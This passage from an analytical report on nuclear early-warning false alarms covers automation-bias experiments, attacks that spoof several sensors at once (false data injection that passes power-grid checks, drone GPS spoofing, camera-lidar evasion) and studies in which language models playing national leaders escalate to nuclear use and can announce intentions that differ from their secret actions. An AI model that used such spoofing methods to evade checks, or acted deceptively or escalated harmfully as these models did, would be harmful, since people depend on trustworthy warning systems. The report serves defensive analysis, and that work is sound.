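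The students made better decisions when the alarms were less reliable. When one alarm in ten was true, they checked nearly every alarm and were right 98% of the time. When nine in ten were true, they were right only 87% of the time, because they had stopped checking many of them. Nearly doubling the time needed for a check had little effect, but adding a third task had a large one.

A corroboration rule would move a crew down the rows of that table. Suppose 1,000 alarms reach a crew, 100 of them true, and the crew decides as accurately as these students. It would make about 20 mistakes. If a rule removed 890 of the 900 false alarms and none of the true ones, about nine in ten of the remaining 110 alarms would be true, so the crew would check fewer of them and make about 14 mistakes. The rule would have removed 99% of the false alarms but less than a third of the mistakes. It would also have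 saved nearly two hours of checking. The few false alarms still getting through would have met the rule's conditions, so they would probably be harder to recognise than the ones it removed.

Students treated green lights similarly. When a green light was right 98% of the time, students who could check almost never did. When it was right 93% of the time, they checked about 40% of green lights, or about 9% if they had the extra task. People therefore respond strongly to a few misses they know about, unless they are busy.

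The students would also obey an alarm that had a 10% chance of being false but would not ignore one that had a 10% chance of being true, even though the penalty for both mistakes was the same. Günzler and Manzey likewise report in *Asymmetries in Human Tolerance of Uncertainty in Interaction with Alarm Systems* that people accept a little uncertainty when they obey an alarm but not when they contradict it. Strategic Command's harsher treatment of unreported launches also pushes regional operators toward obeying alarms. An officer who doubts a warning that has passed an automatic check would have to go against both this tendency and Strategic Command's rule.

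### Advice with ten seconds to decide

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, using a task closer to military work. Each person had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a suggestion from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer.

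People changed their answers 23% of the time. Among those advised by the AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people who knew the least about AI, 25% for people who knew a moderate amount, and 16% for people who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as beginner's overconfidence, where a little knowledge makes people trust AI more and a lot makes them more selective. Describing the aid as extensively tested, rather than still being tested, raised the rate by less than two percentage points.

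Half of the suggestions were correct, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. On a two-way choice, that accuracy is no better than chance, so people who ignored the aid lost nothing on average. They got no feedback during these rounds and could not have learned this.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same task in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted only the easier rounds, in which a person could see the right answer by looking carefully. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of these trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. Only about half of the trials contained wrong advice, so these figures understate how persuasive it was. In a statistical model limited to wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% and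 18.2%.

The cadets' advantage is probably real, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest military education, which includes teaching about AI, but concede that they cannot prove it. The cadets were already better at the task, with 77% correct in the practice rounds compared with 52% for the public. They had also volunteered, and they took part three years after the public did, when AI tools were much more common. The statistical model accounted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, and neither predicted who would follow wrong advice.

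The figures for algorithm aversion are much less convincing. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that people discount good advice more often than they accept bad advice. They say they kept only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But 236 cadets with five easy rounds each, 44% of them with AI advice, would give only 519 trials with advice, whether or not it contradicted the first answer, and the analysis contains 516. Many of the "rejections" may therefore be cadets keeping a first answer that was already right.

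The design also could not measure errors of omission, because participants had no chance to reconsider an answer when no advice arrived. This is a serious gap for corroboration rules, which withhold warnings and so mostly produce silence. Skitka's and Manzey's experiments with students are better evidence on how people treat that silence.

### One verdict or separate readings

These results bear on how a warning center should show its evidence. Some Chinese researchers propose a fused display, which combines infrared and radar data into one verdict. Another option is to show each sensor's data separately and let the officer compare them.

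Skitka tested whether people ignore contrary evidence or fail to look at it. Seventy students read a scenario in which a computer reported a fire in one engine and the gauges showed that the other was failing. Each student made 18 choices, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01. Students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. Another 69 students showed no overall preference in a scenario about a car, in which the computer sometimes recommended doing nothing.

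Skitka concluded that the students in the flight simulator had acted without checking the gauges, rather than checking them and dismissing the readings. This favours separate readings, provided the officer cannot avoid seeing them. Putting the gauges on the same screen as the instruction was not enough in the simulator. In June 1980, by contrast, empty sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the false missile counts, and officers quickly doubted the counts. Officers using a display that hides the radar reading behind a menu would probably behave more like the students than like the officers in 1980.

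However, the tasks in the scenario studies were much easier than judging a real warning. The students had no deadline, and the researchers told them exactly how reliable each source was, a figure that no warning officer has for a nuclear attack.

A fused verdict leads to better decisions if it includes a confidence level. Manzey and colleagues note that alarms with several levels of likelihood have improved decisions when people had no other evidence. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk compared three-level and four-level alarms with a binary alarm. Their comparison suggests how designers might refine the three confidence levels that NORAD's crews already report. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey (2015) treat graded alarms and access to raw data as two ways of helping operators judge whether an alarm is valid, and a warning center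 could provide both.

| | Single fused verdict | Separate readings |
|---|---|---|
| What experiments support | Better decisions than a plain alarm, if the verdict is graded and no other evidence is available | Little blind obedience, if people can see every reading as easily as the verdict |
| Weakness in experiments | People stop checking an alarm that is usually right | Busy people skip the check |
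| Untested in missile warning | Whether crews would notice that "high confidence" came from one fault | Whether officers can compare the readings in the three minutes they have |

No published experiment seems to compare these displays using real warning crews. None of these studies includes a common-cause failure in the sensors, which separate readings would not expose. Separate readings are most useful against faults in the software that combines the data, because they let an officer bypass it.

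### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed its two crew. On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. The system had misidentified both aircraft as threats, whereas in 1991 its software had failed to track a real missile.

Horowitz and Kahn describe both accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures. An error in an automated aid started the cascade, and the established practice of defaulting to the automated settings contributed to it. They also blame failures in the equipment that should have identified friendly aircraft.

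The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reached a similar view in its 2005 review of the Patriot. It reported that the system operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This made sense for the heavy missile attacks the system was designed for, which would leave no time for doubt. But in the Iraq war, allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software had misclassified only one friendly flight in 4,500 as a missile, it would have reported about as many false missiles as real ones. The board wanted operators to be more involved and have more control, with new software, displays and training to support this.

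The closest match to Skitka's simulator is therefore a real setting, with trained soldiers and live weapons. But we can't tell from two accidents how often operators wrongly obeyed the software, because nobody has published a count of the times they overruled it or were right to trust it.

Distrusting an automated system can also cause deaths. According to Kahn and colleagues, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. If that account is right, a crew that trusted the system more would not have shot the plane down.

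### Less noise or less responsibility

Supporters of automated checks can point to the cry-wolf effect, in which operators who meet too many false alarms respond slowly or stop responding. Busy operators do this even when they have the raw data. A rule that removes false alarms should restore their attention. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) adds that automation used well could give leaders more time in a crisis. Skitka's students also made fewer mistakes overall with the monitor than without it.

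The opposing argument is that a check changes who feels responsible for doubting. Horowitz and colleagues warn that poorly designed automation could make early warning systems harder to understand, and that users might surrender their judgment to it in a crisis. They add that systems built on fixed rules often perform poorly in novel situations, which is when an officer would need to take over. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which people made more errors of over-reliance with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This evidence suggests that a highly accurate corroboration rule would leave its crew less prepared for its rare failures than a rule whose accuracy varied.

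Making operators formally responsible may not help much. When Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would be accountable for how they used the automation, the pilots' performance did not change significantly. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable. A promise to keep a human "in the loop" gives an officer responsibility but doesn't ensure that he or she feels accountable.

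Both effects are real, and the number of alarms largely determines which one dominates. If NORAD's conferences in the first half of 1980 lasted 3.5 minutes each, they took up only about 43 minutes of a 24-hour watch. A crew with that workload can check every detection, so a filter would save it little effort and might make it lose the habit of checking. A regional war with hundreds of launches in a day looks more like the version of Manzey's experiment with the extra task, in which people were already skipping checks, so a filter could help much more.

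A mass attack, or a fault that imitates one, would be hard to handle on an otherwise quiet day because the crew would go from too little work to too much within seconds. A rule that made quiet days even quieter would also leave officers with less practice when they needed it. This is another reason to flag doubtful detections instead of deleting them, so that officers can keep examining them during quiet periods.

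### Students, cadets and warning crews

Most of this evidence comes from people who learned the task minutes before they were tested. Manzey's students could earn up to €15 or €22 depending on the experiment, and a mistake could at worst reduce their bonus. Warning officers train for far longer, work in teams, follow checklists, and know how serious a mistake could be.

Horowitz and Kahn defend using the general public by arguing that relatively junior personnel identify aircraft and have no special reason to do it differently from the public. The cadets' results weaken that defence, because the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as similar civilians. But the cadets were not yet experienced officers, and pilots with years of training still shut down engines in response to a false message. Expertise seems to reduce automation bias without removing it. Warning crews probably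 also tend to stop checking a reliable alarm, but the size of the effect could be quite different.

The error rates in these experiments are harder to apply to nuclear warning. Skitka's monitor was wrong on 12 events in 100, and Manzey's detector was wrong more often. A nuclear warning system might raise a false alarm of a mass attack once in an officer's career, or never. If people check less as an aid becomes more dependable, the experiments understate the problem.

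Warning officers see the system report launches every day, and those reports are nearly always right, but its warnings of a nuclear attack have always been false. Officers might therefore believe an attack warning that had passed an automated check, because the launch reports are so reliable, or dismiss it, because every earlier attack warning was false. No published experiment has reproduced this mix of experience or shown which way officers would respond.

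## Research on deceiving several sensors at once

Warning crews have so far had to deal with faults, sunlight, test data and harmless rockets. An enemy could also cause an error by spoofing a sensor or data link with false signals, but none of the known nuclear false alarms seems to have been deliberate. The evidence on spoofing therefore comes mainly from power grids, drones and self-driving cars, which researchers attack to find their weaknesses.

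### Agreement as the attacker's goal

Two sensors rarely give the same false reading by accident unless their faults share a cause. But an attacker who knows that a warning center waits for two sensors to agree will try to make both show the same thing. If the attacker succeeds, the sensors' agreement is not evidence of a missile.

The crisis example shows how much this matters. Two agreeing sensors with a 2% common cause gave an 82% chance of a real attack. Now add a chance that, in any ten-minute window without an attack, somebody successfully fakes both readings:

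| Chance per window that somebody fakes both readings | Likelihood ratio of two agreeing sensors | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47,000 | 82% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 32,000 | 76% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8,100 | 45% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 960 | 9% |

In the third row, a successful fake is as likely as a real attack, so the warning is more likely to be false than true, however accurate the sensors are. A third sensor would help only if the attacker could not fake that one too.

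Nobody has a good estimate of the first column, which depends on motive. A nuclear power has little reason to fake its own attack, since that would invite retaliation. A third party that wanted two other countries to fight would have a reason. A country planning a real attack would instead want to hide its missiles or make the other side's crews distrust their screens.

### False readings that fit the model

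Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how an attacker can pass a consistency check perfectly. A grid's control center collects readings from many meters and uses the equations of the grid to estimate the flow of power everywhere. It then tests for bad data by measuring how far the readings are from what the estimate predicts:

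mismatch = size of (z − H × x)

Here z is the list of readings, x is the estimated state of the grid, and H is a table of numbers describing how the grid is connected. If the mismatch exceeds a threshold, the software reports that some readings are bad.

Suppose the attacker wants to shift the estimate by some amount c. If the attacker adds exactly H × c to the readings, the estimate becomes x + c, and the mismatch becomes

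(z + H × c) − H × (x + c) = z − H × x

This is the same as before, so if the original readings pass the test, the false ones pass too.

For example, a power grid might have three meters, two measuring the power on separate lines and the third measuring the main line that feeds both. The first two readings should add up to the third.

| Readings (megawatts) | Line 1 | Line 2 | Main line | Difference |
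|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 40 | 60 | 100 | 0 |
| Attacker changes one meter | 50 | 60 | 100 | 10 |
| Attacker changes two meters to match | 50 | 60 | 110 | 0 |

The check catches the clumsy attacker in the second row and misses the careful one in the third.

In simulations of five standard test grids, Liu and colleagues found that an attacker who chose the right four meters could always introduce some undetected error. In the largest grid, which had 1,122 meters, controlling one particular quantity usually took about ten. So few are enough because each part of a grid connects to only a few others, so false readings need to be consistent only with neighbouring ones. Attackers who controlled randomly chosen meters needed roughly 30% to 70% of a grid's meters for a reasonable chance of success.

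Engineers already had methods for finding correlated bad readings, but these failed too because they all began with the same mismatch test. The attack is demanding, since the attacker must know how the grid is connected and be able to change the readings. The simulations also used a simplified, linear model of power flow.

Groups of drones can be deceived in a similar way. They can check their satellite navigation by comparing the distances between them, but those distances stay correct if an attacker shifts all their positions by the same amount. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) tested two existing detectors against such a shift. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, neither scored above 0.56. Detectors with an independent fixed reference scored 1.0 once the shift exceeded a certain limit.

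The attacker does not have to preserve the distances exactly. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) describes an earlier attack that preserved them only to within the receivers' normal noise. It also notes that fixed references require extra sensors.

### When half the sensors are corrupt

Better software can't solve this problem if the attacker controls enough sensors. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) proved that a center can be sure of recovering the true state of a system only if the attacker controls fewer than half of its sensors. At best, a system can tolerate two corrupt sensors out of five, one out of three, and none out of two.

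When three sensors should all report the same thing, but one shows an attack and the other two show nothing, the majority is right if at most one sensor is corrupt. If two could be corrupt, then either nothing is happening and one sensor is false, or an attack is under way and two are false. Both explanations fit the readings, so there is no way to calculate which is true.

The limit is a best case. In the power example, the readings 50, 60 and 100 are inconsistent, but any one of the three meters could be the false one, so the system can detect one corrupt meter but can't correct for it. Fawzi and colleagues show that readings taken over time can help, because the laws governing the system limit how its state can change. For almost all systems, enough successive readings raise the tolerance to the maximum.

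Their proof lets the attacker send readings of any size and treats every state of the system as possible. They mention that knowing which states are possible could limit the attacker, but do not pursue it. Plausibility checks supply such knowledge, so a warning center might do a little better than the limit if the attacker could deceive it only by faking a physically absurd state.

For a warning system that counts votes, the number of sensors an attacker must control depends on the aim:

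| Rule | Sensors needed to fake an attack | Sensors needed to hide one |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two | 1 | 2 |
| Both of two | 2 | 1 |
| Two of three | 2 | 2 |

An enemy planning a first strike would care only about the last column. Under two-out-of-three voting, one corrupt sensor can neither trigger a false warning nor suppress a real one, which matches Fawzi and colleagues' limit.

### Cars that miss a real object or stop for a false one

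Many self-driving cars combine a camera with lidar, a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested designers' long-held assumption that an attacker could not deceive both at once. They designed objects, such as a slightly misshapen traffic cone, that the car's software would fail to detect. A single object could deceive both sensors because its shape affects the camera image and the laser reflections.

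| Test | Sensors deceived | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Objects added to 100 recorded scenes per type | Both | More than 90% success |
| Full-size printed cube on a road | Lidar only | Missed in 107 of 108 frames |
| Printed cone on a miniature road, real sensors | Both | Missed at 17 or 18 of 20 positions, depending on the software version |
| Driving simulator | Both | 100 collisions in 100 runs, and none with a normal cone |

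The lidar detected an ordinary box of the same size in 84 of 99 frames, so the cube's shape made the difference. However, the attackers had complete knowledge of the software, and Cao and colleagues never tested a full-size car with both sensors. The best defence they tried reduced the attack's success rate to 66%. Combining the sensors did not help in the simulator because both had already missed the cone when the software compared their results.

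More recently, Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, inserted the same false car or pedestrian into the camera and lidar data of 400 recorded scenes. The software accepted 342 of the false objects (85.5%), accepting 88% of the cars and 83% of the pedestrians.

The 85.5% figure is weaker evidence than it appears. Khan and Hasan copied the false objects from real scenes, so a detector that accepted them was doing roughly what it should with such data. They also assumed that the attacker had already deceived both sensors. On a road, the attacker would have to keep two false signals aligned with a moving car, within a fraction of a second of each other. The experiment supports the claim that consistent false data can defeat fusion, but not that such data is easy to produce. It also does not show how much each sensor, camera or lidar, contributed to the deception.

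*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviews 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars' perception. Only seven attacked systems that combine several sensors, and only some of those seven coordinated attacks on more than one sensor. Most of the studies relied on recorded data, and few showed that their attacks worked in real weather and changing light.

### Fusion can depend on one sensor

An attacker can disrupt some systems that combine sensors by tampering with only one, because that sensor has most of the influence on the result. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated attacks on five programs that combine a camera with radar, tampering with one sensor at a time. Even moderate tampering with the camera severely reduced performance, while tampering with the radar did much less damage. The programs relied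 heavily on the camera's detailed images and filtered or discounted the sparse radar data.

The sensor with the most influence can also change from moment to moment. *SoK: Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes a positioning system in which GPS took over whenever the lidar and motion sensors were both uncertain. False GPS signals sent at such a moment could control the combined result.

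The scoring rule that Chair and Varshney derived in 1986 has the same weakness. In the crisis example, the score starts at −4. Suppose one warning satellite is so reliable that its "yes" adds 5 points, while a "no" from a patchy radar subtracts only 0.4. The total is 0.6, so the center declares an attack on the satellite's evidence alone. That may be the best decision when errors are accidental, but an attacker has to deceive only the satellite. The cruder rule requiring both sensors to report an attack would have blocked the false warning.

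*SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites benchmark results in which fusion made systems more robust against attacks on a single sensor, although attackers who adapted to the fusion method could still bias the result. Zhou and colleagues suggest checking whether the sensors are consistent and estimating each one's reliability separately. A warning center could similarly use a fused score to rank detections while separately requiring the sensors to agree before it reports high confidence.

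### Shared computers, links and screens

Faking both an infrared plume and a radar track would be much harder than deceiving a car. A car's sensors sit close together, and an attacker can stand beside the road. Cao and colleagues point out that the attacker could also buy or rent the same model to study. Warning satellites and radars are thousands of kilometres apart and respond to different physical effects. An attacker would have to send false signals to all of them at the right times, consistent with a single missile moving in a physically possible way. The car experiments are therefore a poor guide to how easily anyone could deceive the warning sensors themselves.

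These studies are a better guide to what happens if false data enter the system after the sensors. Infrared and radar data eventually reach the same computers, communication links and screens. Fawzi and colleagues count an attack on a sensor's data link as an attack on the sensor, because the center receives false readings either way. By that reasoning, if all of a center's data pass through one computer, an attacker who controls that computer controls every sensor, however many satellites and radars the center uses.

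The June 1980 alarms came from a fault at a point that fed several command posts, and the erratic, conflicting missile counts helped officers recognise it. A competent attacker would presumably send every command post the same believable numbers.

Some of NORAD's repairs would also work less well against an attacker than against a fault. The short code NORAD added to each message reveals accidental corruption, but an attacker who can rewrite the message can also calculate a matching code. Cryptographic authentication, which uses a secret key, prevents this unless the attacker has the key or controls the computer that holds it. Modern warning networks presumably use it, though governments don't publish the details.

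Hart and Goldwater noted an air of confusion among the command posts after the alarm of 3 June, and this made them worry about stray data arriving before a real attack. Injecting such data would now count as a cyber attack. It would be easier than faking a missile, because the attacker would not need to make the sensors agree. Conflicting data are enough to make officers distrust their screens, and under a strict corroboration rule they may also be enough to hold back a true warning.

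Connections between military networks could widen the risk. CSIS concluded from a two-year study, including eight tabletop exercises with nearly 150 participants, that nuclear and conventional forces increasingly depend on the same network of sensors. In an exercise about Taiwan, false GPS signals and interference with satellites limited what American players could see during a crisis. The study dealt mainly with escalation rather than forged warnings, but it implies that an attack on sensors in a conventional war could also affect nuclear warning. Deliberately false information could presumably also pass from a regional command to the central American system, the route that worries Hayes.

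There seems to be no public test of whether an attacker could falsify data inside a nuclear warning system. Governments would have good reason to keep such a test secret whatever the result.

### Remedies and their limits

Physically different sensors are the strongest defence against false signals from outside. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) recommends sensors that an attacker would have to deceive in separate ways, because comparing sensors fails if the attacker can falsify both readings. Cao and colleagues' cone shows that different sensors may still respond to the same property of an object.

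*Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (2025) extends the idea to position data on phones and other devices. Its defence compares positions from several independent networks, so an attacker has to falsify more of them. Unlike most of the car studies, the paper used measurements from a field trial with real spoofing signals. The defence's mathematical guarantee requires the uncorrupted sources to outweigh the corrupted ones.

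None of this protects data after they leave the sensors. Protecting them then requires sending infrared and radar data through separate computers and links until a person or a simple program compares them. The direct sensor feeds that exposed the June 1980 error worked in much this way. Separate systems cost more and give technicians more equipment to protect. They may also share a flaw, as some of Knight and Leveson's separately written programs did.

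*Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* also suggests hardware that proves a sensor's output has not been altered. This would reveal changes made on the way to the center, but not a false signal that the sensor had recorded accurately, because the proof would still be valid.

Secret checks make an attack harder to design. The attacker in Liu and colleagues' study has to know how the grid is connected, and in the three-meter example a hidden fourth meter on line 1 would expose the matching false readings. But a secret check, like a secret attack-size threshold, can leak without the government noticing, especially when a warning system operates for decades and many officers and contractors learn how it works. Secrecy also keeps outside critics from examining the checks, whereas Liu and colleagues could find the flaw in the grid's test because engineers had published how it worked.

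Random checks are less vulnerable to a leak, because the attacker can know the method without knowing the next choice. Suppose a center has ten separate feeds, an attacker has falsified six, and an officer opens three at random in the three minutes available. The chance that at least one is genuine is

1 − (6/10 × 5/9 × 4/8) = 83%

If the attacker has falsified nine of the ten feeds, the chance drops to 30%. A computer could compare all ten at once, so random choice is useful mainly when a person is checking, perhaps because nobody fully trusts the computer. Random choice also assumes that the officer would know to believe a genuine feed, even though a simple majority would favour the attacker if six feeds were false and four genuine.

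People who see raw data can notice things that no programmer thought to check, but only if nobody has altered the data. If the same screens show the fused verdict and the sensor readings, someone who controls the screens can falsify both. An officer can bypass the screens by telephoning the radar site and asking what its crew can see. NORAD's open voice line served this purpose in June 1980. The call takes time, and the crew may also be looking at false data.

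Officers whose training emphasises tampering might also suspect it too readily. A real attack would probably begin with missing sensors, broken links and conflicting reports, and these officers might dismiss those signs as forged.

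## Whether an AI system could do the doubting itself

An officer has to look at the rest of the situation to tell forged signs of an attack from real ones. Fixed rules are bad at this because each considers only a few quantities. A program that learned from many examples could consider more. So could a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, if it read intelligence reports and launch notices alongside the sensor data. Whether either could doubt a warning as well as a good officer depends partly on whether anyone can write down what that officer knows.

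### Exceptions without end

In *Circumscription* (1980), the Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy described what he called the qualification problem. To know whether a rowboat can carry people across a river, a program would have to know that the boat has oars and rowlocks, that they are unbroken, and that they fit each other. Someone can always add another condition. McCarthy imagined a puzzle-solver who objects that the boat might leak, and then that a sea monster might swallow it.

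Warning rules have the same problem. If two sensors show a missile, there is an attack, unless the missile is a research rocket or the country's own test, or exercise data has reached the live screens. Engineers mostly learned of such exceptions from the false alarms they caused.

McCarthy did not propose a longer list. He wanted programs to assume that the only obstacles are those that follow from the facts at hand:

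if no known fact defeats the report, treat the report as true

In McCarthy's approach, a program's conclusions are conjectures, which it withdraws if a new fact, such as a notice of a rocket launch, contradicts them. Ordinary logic can't do this, because adding a fact never cancels a proven conclusion. McCarthy added that a cautious program might look for more facts before acting on a conjecture.

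Somebody still has to choose the default. If a report counts as real until a known fact shows otherwise, the system would treat the Norwegian rocket of 1995 as a Trident missile, because the radar crew apparently never received the notice. If a report counts as harmless until something shows otherwise, the system would treat the Japanese aircraft that Lockard detected from Opana as friendly bombers. This choice probably matters more than any single exception on the list.

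McCarthy doubted that probabilities would remove the difficulty. He argued that people settle on a normal interpretation before they think of the strange possibilities, so they never assign probabilities to those possibilities. The designers of the Thule radars apparently did not think of the moon. But his objection is weaker for missile warning than for rowboats, because crews can count false alarms without having foreseen their causes. If a sensor gives 50 false alarms a year, that count includes the ones nobody foresaw. It leaves out errors too rare to have happened yet, including most of the ways two sensors could be wrong together.

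### What the checklist leaves out

Hart and Goldwater asked whether checklists could cover every scenario, but they thought officers facing a real attack would be under such pressure that they would need procedures worked out in advance. They questioned whether training gave controllers the right balance between following the list and using sound judgment.

Podvig thinks checklists and judgment are hard to balance because the checklist overrides judgment too easily, as he believes it did in June 1980. He also argues that judgment is not independent of the procedures. If a command assumes that the enemy could attack at any minute, that assumption shapes both its checklists and its officers' instincts.

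Petrov is the usual example of judgment that was not on any checklist. Chatham House, a London research institute, describes a cue that most retellings leave out. The computer gave the launches its highest reliability grade, which made Petrov suspicious because the system could not technically reach that grade in those conditions. He had spent several weeks debugging the main computer, and he was on duty that night only because a colleague was ill. Blair, who had met him, believed that Petrov had not been conditioned to check boxes and accept the computer's assessment as final.

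A program that combined evidence in the usual way would have treated the high grade as a reason to believe the warning. A programmer could easily have written a rule against impossible grades, but only if they already knew the computer could produce them. Chatham House concludes that programmers could include the number of missiles in an algorithm but could not anticipate every outcome.

Petrov later put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50, but he still reported a false alarm. In the earlier calculation of when launching is justified, 50% was the lowest threshold for any country, and it applied only if the country would lose its whole ability to retaliate by waiting. His report therefore reflected the consequences of each mistake as well as the evidence. A program could weigh those consequences only if its designers had decided beforehand how much worse one mistake was than the other.

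### The reply on behalf of machines

In the American false alarms of 1960, 1979 and June 1980, a computer already had the evidence that exposed the error. If those cases are typical, our incomplete understanding of human judgment matters less than it seems to.

People with plenty of context also make terrible mistakes. On 1 September 1983, less than four weeks before Petrov's alarm, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing all 269 people on board. According to Chatham House, Soviet radar operators had been tracking an American spy plane near the same place, lost it, and picked up the airliner. The fighter pilot reported flashing lights on the aircraft, but nobody on the ground took this as a sign of a civilian flight. The controllers had good reason to expect a spy plane, and the expectation misled them. A program trained to weigh context might have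 made the same mistake for the same reason.

Horowitz and colleagues describe VRYAN, a KGB computer program built to weigh strategic context. It tracked the balance of strength between the superpowers and was meant to alert Soviet leaders when they needed to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to submit information that matched their leaders' fears. The program's assessments then reinforced those fears, and the leaders, many of them engineers, may have given its numbers extra weight. The technology was primitive, but a better algorithm would not have fixed the problem, which lay in the information people supplied.

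Modern systems can search far more data than older ones. Horowitz and colleagues expect that they could help crews pick out both threats and false cues, and help intelligence agencies notice unusual activity by another country's forces. But nobody has data on what precedes a surprise nuclear attack, so the analysts who write the rules may not know the right signs, and a learning system has no examples to learn from. At best, it could report that something is outside the norm, a form of out-of-distribution detection. Even then, a country preparing to retaliate quickly might look much like one preparing to strike first.

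### Language models as national leaders

Most experiments that put AI systems into nuclear crises have used language models, and have tested what they think a government should do rather than whether they can tell if a warning is true. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises an influential 2024 study by Rivera and others, who ran wargames among invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. That study is now mainly of historical interest, because language models have changed a great deal since.

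Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each level:

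| Model | Nuclear threats or displays | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played a leader only 14 times, so the last column represents one case for Gemini and two for GPT-5.2. Gemini's case was deliberate, but both of GPT-5.2's were accidents, caused by the simulation occasionally replacing a player's choice with a more extreme one.

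No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing. GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when a game had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight with a deadline. Warning crews work to deadlines too, but Payne's deadlines were the last turn of a game that a player might be about to lose. He also notes that he could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

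The simulated accidents come closest to a false alarm. Only the player whose move had changed knew it was an accident, so the opponent had to judge whether a sudden escalation was intended. In one game against GPT-5.2, Gemini forecast a nuclear threat, and an all-out strike followed. Payne counts this as a failure to foresee the strike, but GPT-5.2 seems to have chosen only a final warning, which the simulation then turned into war, so Gemini's forecast was probably close to what GPT-5.2 had intended. However, the strike was real within the game, whereas in a false alarm there is no strike.

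### The same question asked five times

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the data company Scale AI, tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. In 76 of them, a nuclear-armed state faced a crisis, and the model had to recommend one of five responses, from no escalation to nuclear use. The researchers varied which country the model advised and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure. They asked every question five times, with the options in random order.

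The models recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of their answers on escalation. They recommended nuclear threats much more often, and the combined share ranged from 8% of answers for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model. That share averaged 31% when the country was North Korea and 10% when it was the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some of this difference may be appropriate, since countries have different nuclear policies.

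All five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of the questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers who consulted such a model a minute apart could get different recommendations. In June 1980, conflicting counts on different screens helped expose the error, but two command posts with conflicting AI assessments would have no sensor reading to show which was right.

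Some of this variation comes from a setting that makes a model's answers partly random. Turning it down would mostly hide the model's uncertainty by making it give the same answer each time. Designers might do better to run the model several times and treat disagreement as a reason for doubt. DeepSeek was the least consistent model, and at least 78% of its nuclear recommendations came on questions where its five runs mixed nuclear and non-nuclear answers. A rule requiring all five runs to agree would have removed those recommendations.

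Agreement between runs is still weak corroboration, because five runs of one model share the same training and errors, like five readings from one sensor. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most consistent model on these questions, with all five answers matching 72% of the time, and it also recommended nuclear use most often.

These results are a poor guide to how well a model would judge a warning. The scenarios had no correct answers, and Jensen and colleagues did not put the same questions to human experts, so nobody knows whether experts would have been more consistent. Neither this study nor Payne's gave a model the duty officer's task of judging, from sensor readings that might be false, whether an attack was under way. It is unclear whether anyone has published such an experiment.

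### Whether a model can withhold a verdict

An AI system that questions warnings must also be able to recognize when its own judgment may be wrong. Researchers call a forecaster calibrated if the events it rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Abstention means declining to answer when the evidence is too weak. Standard tests often reward language models for guessing rather than abstaining, because they score a blank answer the same as a wrong one.

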